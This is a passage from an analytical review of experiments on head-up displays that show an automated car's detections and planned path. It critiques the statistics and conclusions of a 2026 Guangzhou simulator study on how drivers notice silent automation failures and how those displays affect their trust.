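Takeover time fell clearly only when drivers received the reason before the request. Driving quality changed in all three experiments that measured it, mostly for the better. Trust ratings would have been a poor substitute for either measure. In Toronto, average trust was highest among drivers whose display showed only takeover requests and the car's capability, yet they were the least likely to prepare before the car beeped.

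## Failures the car does not announce

Drivers who wait for the car to beep, as some did in the Toronto experiment, have no protection against a silent failure, in which the automation goes wrong without a warning or a takeover request. For example, in a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, Tesla's Autopilot did not detect a lorry turning across the car's path, so it could not alert the driver. Researchers paid little attention to such cases for years. TU Dresden (2022) reported that less than ten per cent of papers covered failures without a takeover request.

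Most of the displays described so far work only if the software has detected the problem. Otherwise, the display keeps showing the objects the car has detected and its planned path. The driver has to compare this with the road and realise that a pedestrian has no outline on the display, or that the planned path runs straight through the pedestrian.

### A missing outline and a wrong path

A driver has to see a pedestrian before she can notice that the display has not outlined him, so a missing outline can't draw her attention to him. Once she notices it, she can tell that the car has not detected him. Without the display, she would have to wait and see whether the car slowed down. At 30 km/h, a car that brakes comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared, has to start braking about 11.6 metres before the pedestrian to stop in time. If it has not begun to slow by that point, it will reach him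 in 1.4 seconds. A driver who notices the missing outline as soon as the pedestrian appears may not have to wait until then.

The planned path can reveal failures that outlines do not. Suppose the car has detected the pedestrian but its planning software has chosen a path through him. His outline looks reassuring, and only the path shows the danger. If the car has not detected him and is heading for him, the missing outline and the path both show the failure.

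### Six failures in one drive

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested an augmented-reality head-up display in a motion simulator in Guangzhou. Their 48 drivers supervised an SAE Level 2 car on a city route, half by day and half at night. Each driver had one of four versions of the display, which showed the car's detections, its planned path, both or neither. The groups were small, with six drivers for each combination of display and lighting.

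Detections appeared as labelled boxes, blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for traffic lights and signs. The path was a translucent green line covering the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for the car's braking and steering margin. The study treats the boxes as support for perception (Endsley's level 1) and the path as support for projection (level 3). Under the Army's definitions, the boxes and the green line are both SAT level 1. None of the displays gave a reason or a confidence value.

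Each driver faced six silent failures. In three, a hazard such as roadworks or a pedestrian crossing against a red light was visible from the start. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first. In one of these, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle as the car drove straight on.

The driver can see the parked vehicle from about 70 metres away. Wang and colleagues report that such cues were visible for at least eight seconds, so the car's average speed cannot have been much above 30 km/h. At first, no display can reveal the failure, because there is no pedestrian to outline yet and a path past a parked vehicle looks normal. The green line also reaches only 25 to 42 metres ahead at 30 km/h, so it initially stops short of where the pedestrian will appear.

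When the pedestrian steps out, a driver with no display sees him but does not know whether the car will brake. If the display shows the boxes, she can notice that he has none. If it shows the path, she can see the green line continue through the spot he is walking into. With both, she can check one against the other but has more to look at. The only early clue is the parked vehicle, which she has to interpret herself.

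A driver counted as having taken over after turning the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event. After each event, whether or not they had taken over, drivers rated their awareness, their trust and how safe they had felt.

| Difference from drivers with no display | Detections | Planned path | Both |
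|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated awareness (average 5.2, highest 7) | +0.61 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Trust (average 45.7, highest 91) | No reliable difference | +15.5 | +20.8 |

Drivers who saw only the detections also rated their awareness 0.45 points higher than those who saw both drawings. Wang and colleagues suggest the combined display overloaded drivers, which is plausible given the earlier findings on clutter, but they did not measure workload.

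Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events the paper counts (85%), on average about 1.1 seconds before the car would have crashed. The researchers call these takeovers successful, but the simulator paused before anyone had to avoid a collision. At 30 km/h, a driver braking hard (8 m/s²) must start at least half a second before impact to stop in time, so some of the takeovers closest to impact could still have ended in a collision.

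The display had no significant direct effect on takeover success (p = 0.2). Lighting and the type of hazard had much larger effects. The odds of a takeover were about nine times as high with visible hazards as with hidden ones, and about 15 times as high by day as at night. For example, if 97% of drivers had taken over by day, that day-night ratio would mean about 68% did so at night.

### Problems in the numbers

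Forty-eight drivers with six events each make 288 events, but the summary covers only 218. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests fit 288, so the tests and the summary seem to use different sets of events, and the paper does not explain why. The success rate was 89% if drivers took over in all 70 missing events and 65% if they took over in none.

The paper is also inconsistent about awareness at night. Awareness is 0.25 points lower at night in the tables and results, but the discussion describes it as higher and attributes this to a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers who trust the car less stay more alert. Drivers did tense their muscles in preparation more often at night, but they also took over less often and later. The "vigilance" label therefore seems wrong, unless the tables give the wrong sign for the difference in awareness.

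The published margins of error for awareness and trust are a bigger concern. They are almost as small as they would be if each driver's six ratings were independent, although the researchers say that their models allowed for differences between people. Treating the ratings as independent would overstate the evidence, as in the truck experiment. By a rough calculation from the published figures, if a driver's ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the gain in awareness from showing detections would no longer be significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p of about 0.12). The effect of the planned path on trust would not be significant either, and that of the combined display would be borderline (p of about 0.06).

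The drivers had also practised on one silent failure and then met six more in a single drive, so they knew what to look for. A missing box on a pedestrian probably meant the car was about to hit him. A driver who sees harmless gaps every day, like those in the Ulm films, may stop reacting to them. Real failures are also rare, and people get worse at watching for rare events. In a simulator study by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, detection of dangerously stopped cars fell by more than 30% over a 40-minute drive.

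### From display to awareness to takeover

Wang and colleagues conclude that the display helped takeovers indirectly, by making drivers more aware, although it had no significant direct effect. They base this on a mediation analysis, which splits the display's effect into an indirect and a direct part. The indirect effect is the display's effect on awareness multiplied by the relation between awareness and success. For the detections, these were 0.840 and 0.512, which gives 0.431 (allowing for rounding). The direct effect is what remains after controlling for awareness.

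The last two columns of the table show total effects, which the paper does not report. Each is the sum of the two routes. Takeover lead time is how long before the collision the driver took over, and its values appear to be in seconds.

| Compared with no display | Success, through awareness | Success, direct | Success, total | Lead time, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | +0.431 | +0.009 | +0.440 | +0.299 |
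| Planned path | +0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 | +0.276 |
| Both | +0.209 | −0.018 | +0.191 | +0.449 |

All three indirect effects on success are statistically significant. Values for success are on the model's own scale, where a total effect of 0.44 would raise a success rate of 80% to about 90%. The planned path has a total effect of almost zero because its direct and indirect effects cancel out. This estimate does not fit the paper's statement that the displays increased takeover success through awareness. The totals are also very uncertain, because the direct effect of the detections alone could plausibly lie between −0.68 and +0.70.

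The best display also differed between the two measures of performance. By these estimates, drivers shown the detections were the most successful, but drivers with the combined display took over earliest. Only the detections had a significant indirect effect on lead time.

The main weakness of the argument is that drivers rated their awareness after they knew the outcome. A driver who has just taken over in time will probably rate her awareness higher than one who has just hit a pedestrian. In that case, success raises the ratings, rather than awareness leading to success. The safety ratings also suggest this. Drivers who felt safer were more likely to have taken over, and the evidence for this was as strong as for awareness. Avoiding a crash could easily make a driver feel safer, whereas it's hard to see why feeling safe would make her intervene.

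An invented example shows how this could produce an indirect effect even if the display is useless. Suppose 100 people drive without a display and 100 with one, and 80 in each group take over in time. Without the display, those who succeed rate their awareness at 5 and those who fail at 3. The display makes everyone feel better informed, so the ratings with it are 6 and 4. Within each group, everyone who succeeds rates their awareness two points higher than everyone who fails, so each point appears to raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points. Because the display raises ratings by one point, the analysis yields an indirect effect of plus 50 percentage points through awareness and a direct effect of minus 50, although the display did not change how many people took over in time. The estimates for the planned path have the same form, a positive indirect effect and an almost equal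 negative direct one.

Drivers' opinions of their own awareness are also a poor guide to what they notice. According to Macquarie University's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers "out of the loop" and at risk*, people using automated driving systems overestimated their awareness and were slower to recognise hazards than people driving by hand. Wang and colleagues found some physical support for the ratings. Higher ratings went with weaker alpha waves over the parietal part of the brain, a common sign of visual attention, but the statistical model explained only about 5% of the variation in those waves. The brain measures also did not fit a model in which the display changed awareness, which in turn changed brain activity.

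Awareness still matters, because a driver who has not noticed a pedestrian will brake only by luck. But to show that a display helps by raising awareness, researchers would have to measure awareness before the outcome, for instance by freezing the simulation just after the pedestrian appears and asking the driver whether the car has detected the pedestrian.

### Earlier tests of the planned path

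Earlier experiments give clearer support for showing the planned path. In one, 48 employees of a car maker supervised a simulated car on an urban expressway for about 20 minutes, with their hands off the wheel. The car then failed to detect an object in its path. Half the drivers had a head-up display that always showed where the car would be in its lane one, two and three seconds later. The other half saw an arrow only when the car planned to change course. Both displays marked detected objects with a yellow triangle.

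After exclusions, 19 of the 21 drivers with the continuous display avoided the object, compared with 13 of the 23 with the occasional arrow (p ≈ 0.01). Drivers with the continuous display also took hold of the wheel earlier (4.0 seconds before the potential collision, versus 2.2) and began steering earlier (3.1 seconds before it, versus 2.0).

In principle, both groups had the same information, since the absence of an arrow also meant that the car was going straight on. Continuous information may have worked better because a visible path leads towards an undetected object, whereas a blank display looks the same whether or not an object is there. The experiment has a simpler outcome than Wang and colleagues' study, because each driver faced only one failure and either hit the object or did not. However, it had no group without a display, and it tested only one kind of failure, so it cannot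 show how drivers would cope with another. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues found in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* that drivers' response times and corrections after steering failures depended on how severe the failure was.

*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler, 2022) compared an augmented-reality display with a conventional one in a simulated city. Each of the 52 drivers faced two unannounced malfunctions of a partially automated car, one affecting its speed and the other its steering. Drivers with the augmented-reality display took over sooner and crashed less often, with no difference in workload. Drivers who avoided a crash drove equally well afterwards with either display. Many drivers still crashed with either display, and the researchers conclude that partially automated cars in cities need a technical fallback.

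Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023), in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, also studied silent failures. Wang and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that drawing the path on the windscreen improves takeovers.

The results for outlines are harder to compare. In Swain, Kaye and Rakotonirainy's *Is my AV crashing*, 394 Australian drivers looked at photos of traffic with the car's planned path drawn on the road, and judged whether a person needed to intervene. They were right 87% of the time. Outlining other road users with boxes made no difference to their accuracy or speed. But these boxes were the same whether or not the path was safe, so they could not reveal a failure, whereas a missing box could in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

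The photo experiment also had no group that saw the photos without a path, so people might have judged some of the scenes just as well from the photo alone. They had been told what safe and unsafe paths looked like, and still took about five seconds to answer when the path was unsafe. That time includes moving a cursor and clicking, but the scene stayed still while they thought. Swain and colleagues had SAE Level 3 cars in mind, which let the driver read while the car drives, and a path on the windscreen cannot warn a driver who is reading.

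### Higher trust in a failing car

Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car more, which Wang and colleagues present as a benefit. But drivers gave every rating after an event in which the car had failed, and it failed in the same events whatever the display showed, so the path gave them no better reason to trust the car's driving. A car that misses six hazards in one drive deserves very little trust, and a display that raises trust in it by 15 to 21 points has probably made calibration worse.

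The drivers may instead have been rating their trust in the combination of car, display and their own supervision. They may be right to trust that combination more when the car shows where it is going, because its mistakes are easier to see and it is therefore easier to supervise. The questionnaire combines trust in all three into one score. The same doubt applies to Feierle and colleagues' experiment, in which trust was also higher with the augmented-reality display even though the car had malfunctioned twice.

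The takeover results do not show whether the higher trust did any harm. Displaying the planned path had a negative direct effect on takeover success, as expected if drivers who trusted the car were less ready to step in, but the effect was not significant (p = 0.3). Drivers who saw the path also do not seem to have taken over later than those with no display.

Swain and colleagues found a pattern that looks more like calibration. People rated their trust after each photo, and the ratings averaged 5.46 out of 7 when the path was safe and 2.24 when it led to a crash. This difference was easy to find, since people had just learned in the experiment to tell the two kinds of path apart. But the ratings could at least show calibration, because the photos included both safe paths and failures.

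The Guangzhou simulator recorded every takeover outside the six failures as an error. These errors could have served the same purpose, but the paper does not report how many occurred with each display. If drivers who saw the path took over as often as the others during failures but less often when nothing was wrong, better judgement would have justified their higher trust. Their trust would have been overtrust if they took over less often in both cases.
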